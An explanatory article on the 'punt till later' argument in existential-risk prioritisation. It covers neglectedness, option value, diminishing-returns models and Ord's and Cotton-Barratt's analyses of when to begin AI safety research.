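# The "punt till later" argument: when work on existential risk can wait

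## What the argument says

The "punt till later" argument, also called the deferral argument, is that some of the work that could protect humanity from extinction should wait. ("Punt" is American slang for putting something off.) People in ten or fifty years may understand the danger better. They may have more money and better tools, or they may do the work whether or not anybody starts today. If any of that is true, an hour or a dollar spent on the problem now may achieve less than it would later, or less than it would on some other problem. The argument matters most to the small community of researchers and donors who work on such dangers, because the money and working years they put into one danger now can't also go to another, or to the same one later.

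The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and returned to it in *Existential Risk*, includes two kinds of outcome: intelligent life from Earth dies out early, or it survives but permanently loses most of its potential for a good future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, use the term more loosely for extinction or any irreversible outcome about as bad. A world dictatorship that could never fall would probably count, but a war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors recovered. Because these outcomes are permanent, nobody gets a second attempt after a failure, which complicates the decision about when to act.

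### How people rank problems

Cause prioritisation means choosing which problems deserve effort first. *Cause prioritization*, an entry on the EA Forum, describes it as the search for the most pressing problems, both across and within fields. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they have. They usually use a framework with three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the first version.

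The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours later made it quantitative. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability, and multiplies three ratios:

good done per extra unit of resources = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources)

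The middle terms cancel, and the formula is written this way because each ratio is easier to estimate than the whole. The last ratio is neglectedness. An extra $1 million a year raises total funding by 10% for a problem that gets $10 million, but by only 0.1% for one that gets $1 billion. If a given percentage increase solves the same share of either problem, the extra million solves a hundred times as large a share of the less-funded one. This reasoning assumes that returns diminish, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* suggests that further progress is roughly ten times harder when ten times the resources are already at work.

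There is no date anywhere in the formula. Neglectedness counts the people and dollars at work today, and 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to allow for effort still to come. Two problems can therefore get the same score although one will be past help in five years and the other can wait a century. The deferral argument is an attempt to put the date back in. (If it succeeds, low urgency also lowers a problem's neglectedness, since more work will arrive before anyone needs the solution.)

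### The premises

For any given problem, the argument runs like this:

1. Work on the problem can still succeed if it starts later. The deadline, meaning the date after which work can no longer help, is probably some way off.
2. Later people will know more about which risks matter and what helps against them, and nobody can take back effort that went into a mistaken guess.
3. A unit of resources will achieve more later even if knowledge stays the same, because savings grow or tools improve.
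4. Other people will do the work in time, whatever the person deciding now chooses to do.
5. The gain under premise 2, 3 or 4 is larger than the loss from waiting, including the chance that the deadline comes first.

Conclusion: for now, resources for the problem should stay in reserve or go elsewhere.

The conclusion needs premises 1 and 5 and at least one of premises 2, 3 and 4. People who make the argument often combine those three without distinguishing them, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, did in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research on a distant risk has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Through lack of knowledge, it might address the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way (premise 2). Later tools might have made it easy (premise 3), or others might have done it anyway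 (premise 4). Ord offers the figure of a tenth as a judgement, without a calculation, which would need three separate estimates.

Premise 2, on knowledge, has two parts. The first is that we see distant problems poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness, and few people would deny it. The second is that present work goes to waste if the guess behind it was wrong. That may well be true of ten years of research on one particular safety method, but it isn't true of a degree in statistics, because its holder can use it on whichever problem turns out to matter.

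Leverage is a separate reason to wait, and it can apply even to somebody who already knows exactly what to do. Her savings may grow. Ord estimates that at a real return of a few per cent a year, they would buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Her tools may also improve. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If AI is about to speed it up dramatically, somebody who searches for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only to the few years before the new method arrives, after which her results are "swamped". The example assumes both that the tool will exist and that somebody else will use it.

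Premise 4, that somebody else will do the work, is the least demanding reason to wait and the hardest to pin down. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* states it separately from short-sightedness: only people alive now can act on near-term risks, whereas others can deal with later risks when the time comes. The premise does not depend on savings growing or on present ignorance, but it does require that enough of those others exist and that they do not all reason in the same way. If every potential asteroid researcher leaves the work to someone else, nobody will do it. A donor who expects others to solve the problem should spend her money on something else, rather than save it for this problem as she should if she expects to know more in ten years.

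### What exactly waits

People who recommend waiting may mean different things. Often they mean postponing direct work, which is research, engineering or lobbying on the problem itself. Ord wants training, recruitment and the building of general-purpose resources to come before direct work, because they keep their value when priorities change.

A donor can also defer money by investing it and making grants in a later decade. This is the more sweeping choice because it postpones both direct work and training, unless another funder steps in.

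A decision can also wait while work on it continues. For example, a government can put off choosing between two rules while it pays for studies of both.

Deferring a dangerous technology differs from deferring protective work, because it also postpones the danger and so allows more time to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for instance, suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, to give society longer to think about how to govern settlement. Someone can consistently support such a delay and want the protective work to start immediately. The downside of delay is also different. In a paper on when to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), Bostrom points out that everyone now alive is on course to die within decades, and the old and gravely ill much sooner. A long delay would deprive them of any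 benefits the technology might bring them.

### The value of waiting for information

Economists worked out the logic of premise 2 while thinking about wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Claude Henry, 1974) study choices that nobody can undo and whose value will become clearer with time. Both papers find that a planner who takes the prospect of learning into account should be slower to make an irreversible change than a simple comparison of expected benefits would suggest, because acting now gives up the chance to learn more first. The value of that chance is called quasi-option value.

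OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with a forest that a planner can clear for farming, now or one period later. She knows what the farmland is worth but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic information or very little. If she waits and then keeps the forest, she gets 320 if it contains valuable information and 60 if it doesn't. If she waits and then clears it, she gets 140. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

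A planner who must decide today will clear the forest, because clearing is worth 200 and keeping is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 60 = 190. A planner who can wait will keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise. That policy is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate choices, here 230 − 200 = 30. The calculation assumes no risk aversion, so the gain comes entirely from being able to act differently in the two cases.

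The argument works only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. Without learning, there is nothing to gain by delay, according to the OECD paper. Some questions about existential risk, such as which kind of AI system people will build, will probably become clearer as the date approaches. Others become clearer only if somebody studies them, and that study cannot wait. For this reason, Ord makes an exception to his own advice: some specialist research may have to come early, to show whether a risk is credible at all.

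A bigger problem with applying the forest example to existential risk is that nothing gets worse in the forest while the planner waits. The OECD paper warns that climate change is different. Governments that wait for better science avoid costs they could never recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. Most existential risks look more like climate change than like the forest in this respect.

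The forest is a much better model for deferring a dangerous technology than for deferring protection against it, because clearing the land is irreversible and the lesson is to delay irreversible acts. Someone who starts protective work too early loses some money and some years, but someone who starts too late may lose everything. Quasi-option value can still favour delaying protection, but only if the deadline is unlikely to arrive first, and the economics of forests doesn't help us estimate that likelihood.

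### A worked example

Suppose two dangers look equally likely to be the real one, and a donor can afford to tackle only one. Her work will succeed if she picks the real danger and will otherwise be useless. If she guesses now, she succeeds with probability 0.5. If she waits ten years, she will learn which danger is real, but by then it may be too late to act.

If the deadline has a 20% chance of coming first, waiting succeeds 80% of the time and is clearly better than acting now. At 50% the two policies tie, and above that waiting is worse. At 60%, for example, it succeeds only 40% of the time. In general, if her guess today is right with probability *p* and the deadline comes first with probability *q*, she should wait when 1 − *q* is greater than *p*. The better her present guess, the lower the deadline risk must be to justify waiting. If she is already 80% sure, she should not wait when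 the chance of being too late is above 20%.

The example overstates the case for waiting because it assumes that ten years reveal the whole truth. If they instead raise her chance of picking the right danger from 0.5 to 0.7, then with the same 20% deadline risk, waiting succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, barely better than guessing. The break-even deadline risk falls from 50% to about 29%. She will also rarely know *q* precisely. For AI, Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence does not pin down when the transformative effects will begin.

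The donor's choice also depends on whether other people will solve the problem without her. Suppose again that there is full learning and a 20% risk of an early deadline, and that others have a 75% chance of solving the problem if the deadline comes late but no chance if it comes early. Waiting then adds only 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the chance of success, because others will usually have solved the problem before she acts. Guessing now adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the early deadline and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1 for the late one, which also totals 0.2 (assuming that her success is independent of theirs). If others have more than a 75% chance of solving the problem by a late deadline, guessing now beats waiting.

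The surer a donor is that others will deal with the problem later, the less reason she has to save up for it, so premise 4 does not simply strengthen premise 2. She should either leave the problem alone or work on it today in case the deadline comes early.

### Patient and urgent longtermists

Much of the debate over deferral has taken place among longtermists, who hold that what matters most about our actions is their effects over thousands or even millions of years. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, defines the view roughly this way in the interview *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Urgent longtermists think that moments with great influence on the long-run future will come within the next few decades. Patient longtermists expect the crucial moments later, or at least see nothing special about the present. According to *The emerging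 school of patient longtermism* (80,000 Hours, 2020), they would meanwhile study which problems matter most, build a lasting movement, save money and acquire useful skills.

As Todd explains to Koehler, a patient longtermist can think that there is plenty of existential risk now and that there will be at least as much in two hundred years, or that people will understand the risks better by then. The two camps disagree about the influentialness of the present, MacAskill's term for how much expected good a unit of resources can do if spent directly now.

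The dispute between urgent and patient longtermists is about whole periods of history, while the deferral argument concerns one problem at a time, so a position on one doesn't settle the other. An urgent longtermist who expects dangerous AI within ten years has good reason to put off work on a threat from the 23rd century. A patient longtermist may fund some direct work today because, as 80,000 Hours observes, a movement grows more easily when it tackles real problems. Hardly anyone is purely urgent or purely patient, and in practice they disagree mostly about how much to do now and how much to leave for later.

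People also change their positions as their estimates of the deadline change. In 2020 MacAskill gave one of the main arguments for patience, that we probably do not live at the most influential time ever. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours he said he had "really changed" his view and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. His paper with Moorhouse still recommends leaving some problems for later, including nanotechnology, but most of its discussion of deferral concerns problems that cannot wait.

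## Why a problem that can wait may not be neglected

Most claims that existential risk is neglected are based on the resources it receives now, which is also how the EA Forum's entry *Neglectedness* defines the word. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord notes that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. This shows how little the world was doing at the time, but how much good an extra dollar would do also depends on how much later work will come in time to help.

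Today's effort is nearly all the effort that will ever go into preventing a danger that arrives next year, but it may be less than a hundredth of the total for a danger fifty years away.

An essay on the EA Forum argues that longtermists make distant problems look more neglected than they are, because they add up the harm over centuries but the effort over only a year or so. It gives the example of Nadja, whose parents care as much about their distant descendants as about her and can pay for one university education. Nadja already gets plenty of support, while nobody is doing anything for a certain descendant several generations away. It would be odd for her parents to conclude that the descendant's education is the more neglected cause and pay for that instead, since the descendant will have parents of her own who will do their best for her. The essay makes an exception for problems that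 people can only deal with before the descendant's parents are born.

*How to factor urgency when comparing problems?* (lamparita, 2025), a post on the same forum, asks how to weigh a problem that must be solved this century against a larger one that need not be. Michael St Jules replied that urgency is part of neglectedness, provided that neglectedness "accounts for future resources that will otherwise be spent on the problem". Others will probably come to work on a problem that isn't urgent, but they may come too late to help with one that is.

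St Jules's proposal avoids a technical problem with making urgency a separate factor. Two years earlier, jackchang110 (2023) had suggested such a factor in *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?*, and Pablo Stafforini objected that the formula has no natural place for one. A fourth ratio would have to cancel with the others, as the existing three do. St Jules only changes what goes into the third ratio, neglectedness, so he doesn't need a fourth.

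The proposal doesn't capture everything that people mean by urgency. In the 2023 discussion, Charlie Guthmann gave the example of a student with a quiz on Monday, worth 10% of her grade, and a test on Friday, worth 20%. She should probably study for the quiz first, although it matters less, because she can study for the test on Tuesday. Nobody else will sit the test for her, so urgency, not neglectedness, determines the order of her work. St Jules's wider count covers premise 4 of the deferral argument, that others will do the work, but not the reasons to do it oneself later.

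Donny Feng (2026) describes a common justification for the neglectedness heuristic, which is that an area neglected now is unlikely to get much attention from others in future, so nobody will duplicate what a donor does there. In *The Precipice*, by contrast, Ord expects later risks to be less neglected, because humanity will be more powerful and more people will be aware of its predicament. Either forecast could be right for a particular problem, but neither follows from how much people spend on it today.

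### What to measure

Neglect is easiest to measure by counting money and staff, but it can also be measured by how much people care about an outcome. In 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), Paul Christiano argues that somebody who values an outcome K times as highly as society does should expect about K times the usual return from investing in it, other things being equal.

Suppose society values ten units of some outcome, such as preventing animal suffering, as much as a certain basket of other goods. If society has already funded every opportunity it considers worthwhile, the ten units and the basket will also cost about the same. A donor who cares ten times as much about the outcome values a single unit as much as the basket. She can buy ten units for the price of the basket, so by her values her money achieves ten times as much as it would if she spent it on the basket. Christiano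 adds that she should compare herself with the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause among those who still contribute to it. 80,000 Hours published the argument as research notes and was unsure how much weight to give it.

For a distant danger, the relevant investor is the marginal one at the time the work would otherwise happen. Someone who worries today about a catastrophe in 2080 cares about it far more than most of her contemporaries, many of whom expect to be dead by then. By 2070 it will threaten voters and their children, so self-interest will motivate much of the work that now depends on unusual concern like hers. K should therefore fall as the date approaches, but probably not to 1. Most of what an existential catastrophe destroys lies in later generations, and people in 2070 may care as little about the generations after them as people do today.

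Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, separates three meanings of neglectedness: that extra resources would go to promising projects, that one cares more about the problem than the rest of society does, or that few people and little money are devoted to it. Only the first matters in itself. The other two are easier to measure, and Oesterheld treats them as proxies that have to be translated into the first using a curve of diminishing returns. These curves differ in scale and shape. *Against neglectedness*, another forum essay, compares eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, with creating a robust system of global governance. The second job is larger by orders of magnitude, so a thousand extra people would use up its best opportunities much more slowly. A donor who expects many people to work on a problem by 2070 therefore also needs some idea of how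 quickly their work will reduce the value of hers.

### The 1/R rule

A simple assumption about the curve gives a definite answer. Let R be all the work that a problem gets before its deadline, including work that people have already done. Suppose that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of R, so that every doubling of R adds the same amount to the chance:

chance of success = a + b × log R

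The slope of this line at any point is b/R, so one more unit of work adds about b/R to the chance of success. If a problem gets ten times as much work, the next unit adds a tenth as much.

The 1/R in this result is the neglectedness term in the formula that 80,000 Hours uses. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that the logarithm follows if tractability stays constant, meaning each 1% increase in resources solves the same share of the problem. The deferral argument changes only which total is used for R.

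Not knowing how hard a problem is can also justify the logarithm. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, considers a problem that is solved completely once people have put in some amount of work D, and not at all before then. If nobody has any idea how large D is, it may be as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Going from 100 units of work to 1,000 then adds the same chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work.

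A field of many separate problems behaves similarly. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude and have little to do with their benefits. If ten problems take about 1 unit of work each, ten take about 10 and ten take about 100, then each group brings roughly the same benefit for ten times the work of the group before it. He also tested how much this depends on researchers choosing problems wisely. In a spreadsheet with a hundred problems, all receiving equal effort at once, the return on an extra unit of work fell to about a quarter as total work rose from 200 to 1,000. The logarithmic rule predicts a fall to a fifth, which is close enough given how uncertain the inputs to any real calculation would be.

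There is some evidence from actual research. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate while spending on drug research grew exponentially, which is the pattern that Cotton-Barratt would expect from logarithmic returns. He also cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who inferred the same law in 1978 from the pace of first-rate scientific discoveries. (As Cotton-Barratt admits, the exhaustion of easy targets may not be the whole explanation for the drug figures.)

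Patients benefit from a medical treatment as soon as it exists, so research that only brings a discovery forward by a year still saves a year's worth of lives. With an existential risk that can only arrive on a certain date, a solution found thirty years ahead is worth no more than one found the month before, so early work helps only if it changes what is ready by that date. If the danger could arrive in any year, early work is more like medical research, because earlier protection also covers the years in between.

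### Where the rule breaks down

The logarithm is a rough guide for the middle of a field's development, but at the beginning returns can rise before they fall. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) describes looking for animal-welfare causes that nobody had worked on, such as the treatment of fish sold as bait. There was no knowledge to build on, a new organisation would have consisted entirely of beginners, and potential supporters had never heard of the issue. MacAskill, in an interview that Šimčikas quotes, says returns follow an S-curve, in which people at first are only working out where they could contribute, and returns increase as they find out.

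The 1/R rule is badly wrong at the bottom of such a curve because it assigns enormous value to the first unit of work, which may go entirely on set-up. The need for set-up can favour waiting, since a small donor gains little by starting a field that a government will later start with a thousand times her budget. It can also favour starting now, if set-up consists of training people and testing ideas, which take years however much money there is. Šimčikas calls set-up costs a minor argument against new causes, and says the value of finding out whether a cause is promising can outweigh it.

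Another exception is problems that pay off only when all the work is done. *Against neglectedness* calls these clustered value problems and lists vaccines and cold fusion among its examples. If the total amount of work needed is known and fixed, every unit of it is equally necessary, so the early ones aren't worth more. Suppose a problem is known to need 10,000 units. An extra unit is useless whether everybody else will supply 1,000 or 20,000. Returns are modeled as logarithmic because the threshold is unknown, so partial knowledge of it changes the curve. The Global Priorities Project version of Cotton-Barratt's post describes a task with a mysterious part and a routine part known to need 1,000 units, so the first 999 units have no chance of finishing it.

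Returns may also diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt reports a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total, but in new fields it grew with the square root. If progress on a problem also grows with the square root of the work done, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/√R, and a hundredfold increase in other people's work reduces that value only tenfold. Counting contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress, as Cotton-Barratt says, but the possibility matters because much work on existential risk takes place in young fields.

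### Two problems, ten and fifty years away

Suppose two dangers are equally bad and equally hard to prevent. People now put 100 units of work a year into each, so by that measure they are equally neglected. The work on each will grow by 5% a year, but the first danger has a deadline in year 10 and the second in year 50.

The total after n years is 100 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.05, which is about 1,258 units by year 10 and about 20,935 by year 50. Under the 1/R rule, one more unit is worth 1/1,258 on the first problem and 1/20,935 on the second (leaving out the constant b, which is the same for both). The extra unit therefore does about 17 times as much good on the problem with the early deadline. If progress follows the square root instead, it does only about 4 times as much good there.

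Now suppose the later date is uncertain. There is a 20% chance that the window of opportunity on the second problem will close in year 10, and an 80% chance that it will stay open until year 50. It is tempting to work out the average amount of effort, 0.2 × 1,258 + 0.8 × 20,935, which is about 17,000, and to conclude that the extra unit is worth 1/17,000. The gap would still be more than 13 times. But the donor wants the average value of her unit, and so she must average 1/R:

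0.2 × 1/1,258 + 0.8 × 1/20,935 ≈ 1/5,070

The gap shrinks to a factor of about 4. The two methods differ because her work is worth much more when few others have had time to contribute. About four-fifths of the expected value of her unit comes from the one case in five where the window closes early.

The table gives the size of the gap for other probabilities, and for a second problem whose deadline would otherwise fall in year 100.

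| Chance that the window closes in year 10 | Gap if it otherwise closes in year 50 | Gap if it otherwise closes in year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 208 |
| 1% | 14 | 68 |
| 5% | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Fifty more years of other people's work make the gap twelve times as large if the window has no chance of closing early, but hardly change it if that chance is 20%. In general, if the chance of closing early is *q*, the gap can never exceed 1/*q*, however much work comes afterwards. To dismiss a problem as a hundred times less pressing on these grounds, someone must therefore be at least 99% sure that its window won't close early.

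### Four conditions

The step from "this can wait" to "this is not neglected" depends on four conditions, all of which the example took for granted at first:

1. The window of opportunity stays open until late.
2. Later people will care about the problem and have the resources to work on it.
3. Their work can replace work done now.
4. The deadline is late with high confidence.

The first can fail even when everybody knows the date of the danger. Campaigners who want to prevent octopus farming will probably find it easier before companies have built the farms than after thousands of people earn their living there. The easier solution is available now, even though the suffering might be decades away. MacAskill and Moorhouse name time lags and early precedents among the reasons why a problem may need attention before it arrives. R should then include only the work that people do while the easier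 solution is still available, which in the example would be 1,258 units rather than 20,935. If a harder solution remains available afterwards, the right figure is somewhere between the two.

The second condition is a forecast, and the result is sensitive to it. If both problems in the example received a constant 100 units a year, the totals would be 1,000 and 5,000, so the later problem would receive 5 times as much as the earlier one instead of 17 times. If interest in both faded by 5% a year, the later problem would receive about 1,846 units in 50 years, little more than twice the total for a problem with a deadline in year 10. Nadja's descendant could count on parents who loved her, and we can similarly expect future people to work on dangers that visibly threaten them. We can much less safely assume that they will take up a problem whose victims have no vote, or one that a powerful group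 profits from.

The third condition is implicit in adding up R, which treats a unit from year 1 and a unit from year 49 as interchangeable. Often they aren't. A study that follows children for thirty years can't begin in year 45. Some research also has great serial depth, meaning that it consists of many steps that people must take one after another, so adding more people late can't speed it up. For such work, the effort that others will make near the deadline should count for little or nothing.

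Early work can also be worth more than the unit it directly adds if it brings in later work. Suppose a donor's support in the first year makes the field permanently 1% larger. She has then added about 13 units to the first problem by year 10, or about 209 to the second by year 50. Either way she has raised R by 1%, which under the logarithmic assumption is worth the same whatever the size of R, so the gap of 17 disappears. This is the most favourable case for early work, and it is probably rare, since many of the people early donors recruit would have joined later anyway. But it shows how someone can accept the 1/R rule and still think a field's first years are a good time to help it grow.

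The table has already tested the fourth condition. It is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook, because "probably not for fifty years" sounds like a late deadline even when there is a 20% chance that the deadline is in ten years. That chance contributes most of the value of working now. A donor persuaded by this reasoning should also choose work that would be useful if the deadline came early. Cotton-Barratt has modelled the same trade-off for AI safety research.

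### If everyone defers

The argument relies on a forecast of what other people will do, and those people can make the same argument. A donor who passes over the second problem because it will get 20,935 units of work is relying on other donors to fund it.

The harm this does depends on where the future effort comes from. Suppose everyone waits until year 40. If economic growth has increased the resources people are willing to commit, they could start at the level the field would have reached anyway, about 704 units a year, and still put in some 8,855 units by year 50. The later problem would get less than half the expected work, but seven times as much as the urgent one. If the growth was supposed to come from researchers training other researchers, it won't have happened, because there were no researchers to do the training. The field then starts at 100 units a year in year 40 and reaches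 1,258 by the deadline, exactly the total for the urgent problem. The later problem had looked 17 times less neglected, but it ends up equally neglected because everyone relied on that expectation and waited.

It is even more dangerous for everyone to defer a problem when its deadline might come early. If the second problem's window has a 20% chance of closing in year 10, a donor who assumes the others won't change what they fund finds that her money does four times as much good on the first problem, so she moves all of it there. If every donor does this, nobody works on the second problem in the first decade, and there is a 20% chance that the window closes before anyone starts.

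The donors would do better to decide as a group. Suppose that they control all the money for both problems, that total effort will grow whatever they choose, and that everything goes to the second problem once the first deadline has passed. They should then divide the money so that an extra unit is worth the same on either problem. Under the 1/R rule, this means keeping a little over a third of the second problem's first-decade budget on that problem and lending the rest to the urgent one. If they were certain that the second window would stay open, they should lend all of it, and it would do no harm if every donor deferred. Deferral goes wrong in the uncertain case because each donor treats a quantity as fixed when it depends on reasoning that all the donors share.

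Current spending gives a donor some ambiguous evidence about how other funders reason. sbehmer (2018), in *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?*, argues that low spending is a weak sign of good opportunities when other funders have similar values, are well informed and behave fairly rationally. Such funders may have looked at the problem and found nothing worth funding. They may also have decided to fund it in twenty years, in which case the problem is less neglected than it looks, or each may be relying on someone else to fund it then, in which case it is more neglected. Low spending fits all three explanations, so it is worth asking the funders which is true.

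A donor can also sort the future workers in her forecast by why they would work on the problem. A government whose citizens are in danger, or a company that will be liable for the damage, would probably act without having heard of the deferral argument, so that work belongs in R. But whatever persuades her to wait will probably also persuade funders who share her values and read the same essays, so their future work belongs in R only if they have committed themselves to it. This correction may hardly matter for a danger that is familiar to governments, but in a field of a few dozen like-minded people it could remove nearly all the work she was counting on.

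## AI safety research begun decades early

In 2014 a few small institutes did most of the world's research on how to keep a future AI system under control. Their researchers couldn't experiment on such a system because nobody knew how to build one. They could start on the technical problems anyway, or first spend a decade or two making their field larger and better informed. Ord and Cotton-Barratt, both in Oxford, gave them rather different advice.

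### Ord's advice for the next decade

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) recommends about ten years of growth and planning, with most of the technical research left to later decades. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer, then finds that regulation would have achieved more. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she relied on luck more than she had to by starting at once.

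This nearsightedness is the only one of Ord's five effects that favours delay. Course setting, which means checking that a movement is working on the right thing, is more valuable early because each year spent on the wrong thing adds to the wasted effort. Self-improvement is also more valuable early. Someone who takes a degree at twenty has longer to use it than someone who takes it at fifty, and an organisation that learns to raise $1,000,000 a year instead of $10,000 gains more the sooner it learns.

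The largest estimates are for movement growth. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later, since some recruits bring in others. This effect lasts only until the movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

Serial depth is the only effect that favours starting the research itself early, and Ord was less certain of it than of the others. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, which would hardly justify starting in 2014 on a problem expected around 2040. But these examples are a doubtful guide, because companies usually have some idea of what they are building.

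Ord estimated that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on a better direction could be worth ten times as much. If he meant both figures relative to research done later, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would have been worth about a hundred hours of research that year. Both figures are judgements, and Ord asked for quantitative models.

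Ord did make an exception for some early research, but only for the sake of its side effects. It might test whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the subject, or help with fundraising. A commenter on the EA Forum replied the next day that a movement needs interesting research to form around if it is to attract researchers rather than people who only want to talk. The commenter also thought that working on concrete problems teaches things that planning can't, and that a movement that saves its efforts for later may have disbanded by then. If the commenter is right, Ord's exception covers a good deal of research.

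### The survey he relied on

The dates came from a survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. Among the 29 who replied from the hundred most-cited authors in AI, the median was 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away.

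The earlier date is largely due to who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, and most of them thought the field should be trying to build it. The median date for these 72 was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 for the other three groups. Müller and Bostrom also warned that predictions about AI tend to be for about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made.

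Ord used only the survey's 50% dates, but the early end of the forecast matters at least as much as the middle when deciding whether to wait. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, only eight years after Ord's essay, so someone who trusted the survey faced a one-in-ten chance of losing nearly all the time they were counting on.

Another commenter in July 2014 questioned whether 25 to 35 years was a long time. Suppose AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty, and most safety research will happen after the first twenty. A researcher who starts now would then contribute a larger share of the total if AI arrives in ten years. Cotton-Barratt calculated the value of this effect.

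### Cotton-Barratt's first model

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers two cases, in which roughly human-level AI arrives either "soon", within twenty years, or "later", in the fifty years after that. He leaves out still later dates because present work probably matters less to them. If AI is coming soon, there is no time to raise a new generation of researchers, so people should work directly on the technical problems, perhaps by guessing what kind of AI it will be. If it is coming later, Ord's advice makes more sense.

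The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. An extra unit of work on a problem is then worth the probability that the problem arises, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it. For the second of these Cotton-Barratt uses logarithmic returns, as in the 1/R rule, so that the chance falls in proportion to the total work the problem will receive. Writing S for the soon problem and L for the later one, the ratio of their values is:

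v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, and *n* is the relevance of work done today compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived, so *n* falls as nearsightedness gets worse. The variable *r* is the total work the problem will get before its deadline if it turns out to be the real one. The formula divides by *r* because an extra unit of work is less valuable when others do more.

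Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and five people estimated each of the other ratios without one. The last row is from his second model.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of soon and later AI | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
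| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work, past and future | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work up to the present | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median values, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the soon problem is worth about three times as much as one on the later problem, even though later AI is more than four times as likely. Most of the difference comes from *r*, because the later problem will receive decades more work and a richer world will be able to fund it.

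A fuller version in the appendix also allows one problem's difficulty to be more uncertain than the other's. Even if one difficulty could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude and the other across three, the result changes by only a factor of two.

### When early work brings in more work

The second model makes the opposite assumption, that attention to each problem grows exponentially and that the growth comes from the work people have already done. Anybody who makes the field 1% larger today then leaves it 1% larger for good. The formula is shorter:

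v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The new term *h* is all the work on a problem so far. Suppose researchers have put 100 years of work into the soon problem and 300 into the later one. One more year raises the first total by 1% and the second by a third of 1%, and those percentages persist until the deadline. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total. If both problems were certain to arise, the extra year would therefore do three times as much for the soon problem. But soon AI is only 0.22 times as likely as later AI, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon one.

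The models disagree about what happens to a year of early work on the later problem. In the first, decades of other people's work dilute it. In the second it grows along with theirs, so the tenfold difference in total work drops out and only the threefold difference in past work remains. Nearsightedness drops out as well, because the second model counts only growth. (Putting the 1.5 back would give 0.99, almost exactly a tie.)

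Cotton-Barratt chose the assumptions to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Growth is unlikely to continue at the same rate until the deadline, as he says, and assuming a constant rate favours the later problem. It is also unlikely that early work has no influence on future work.

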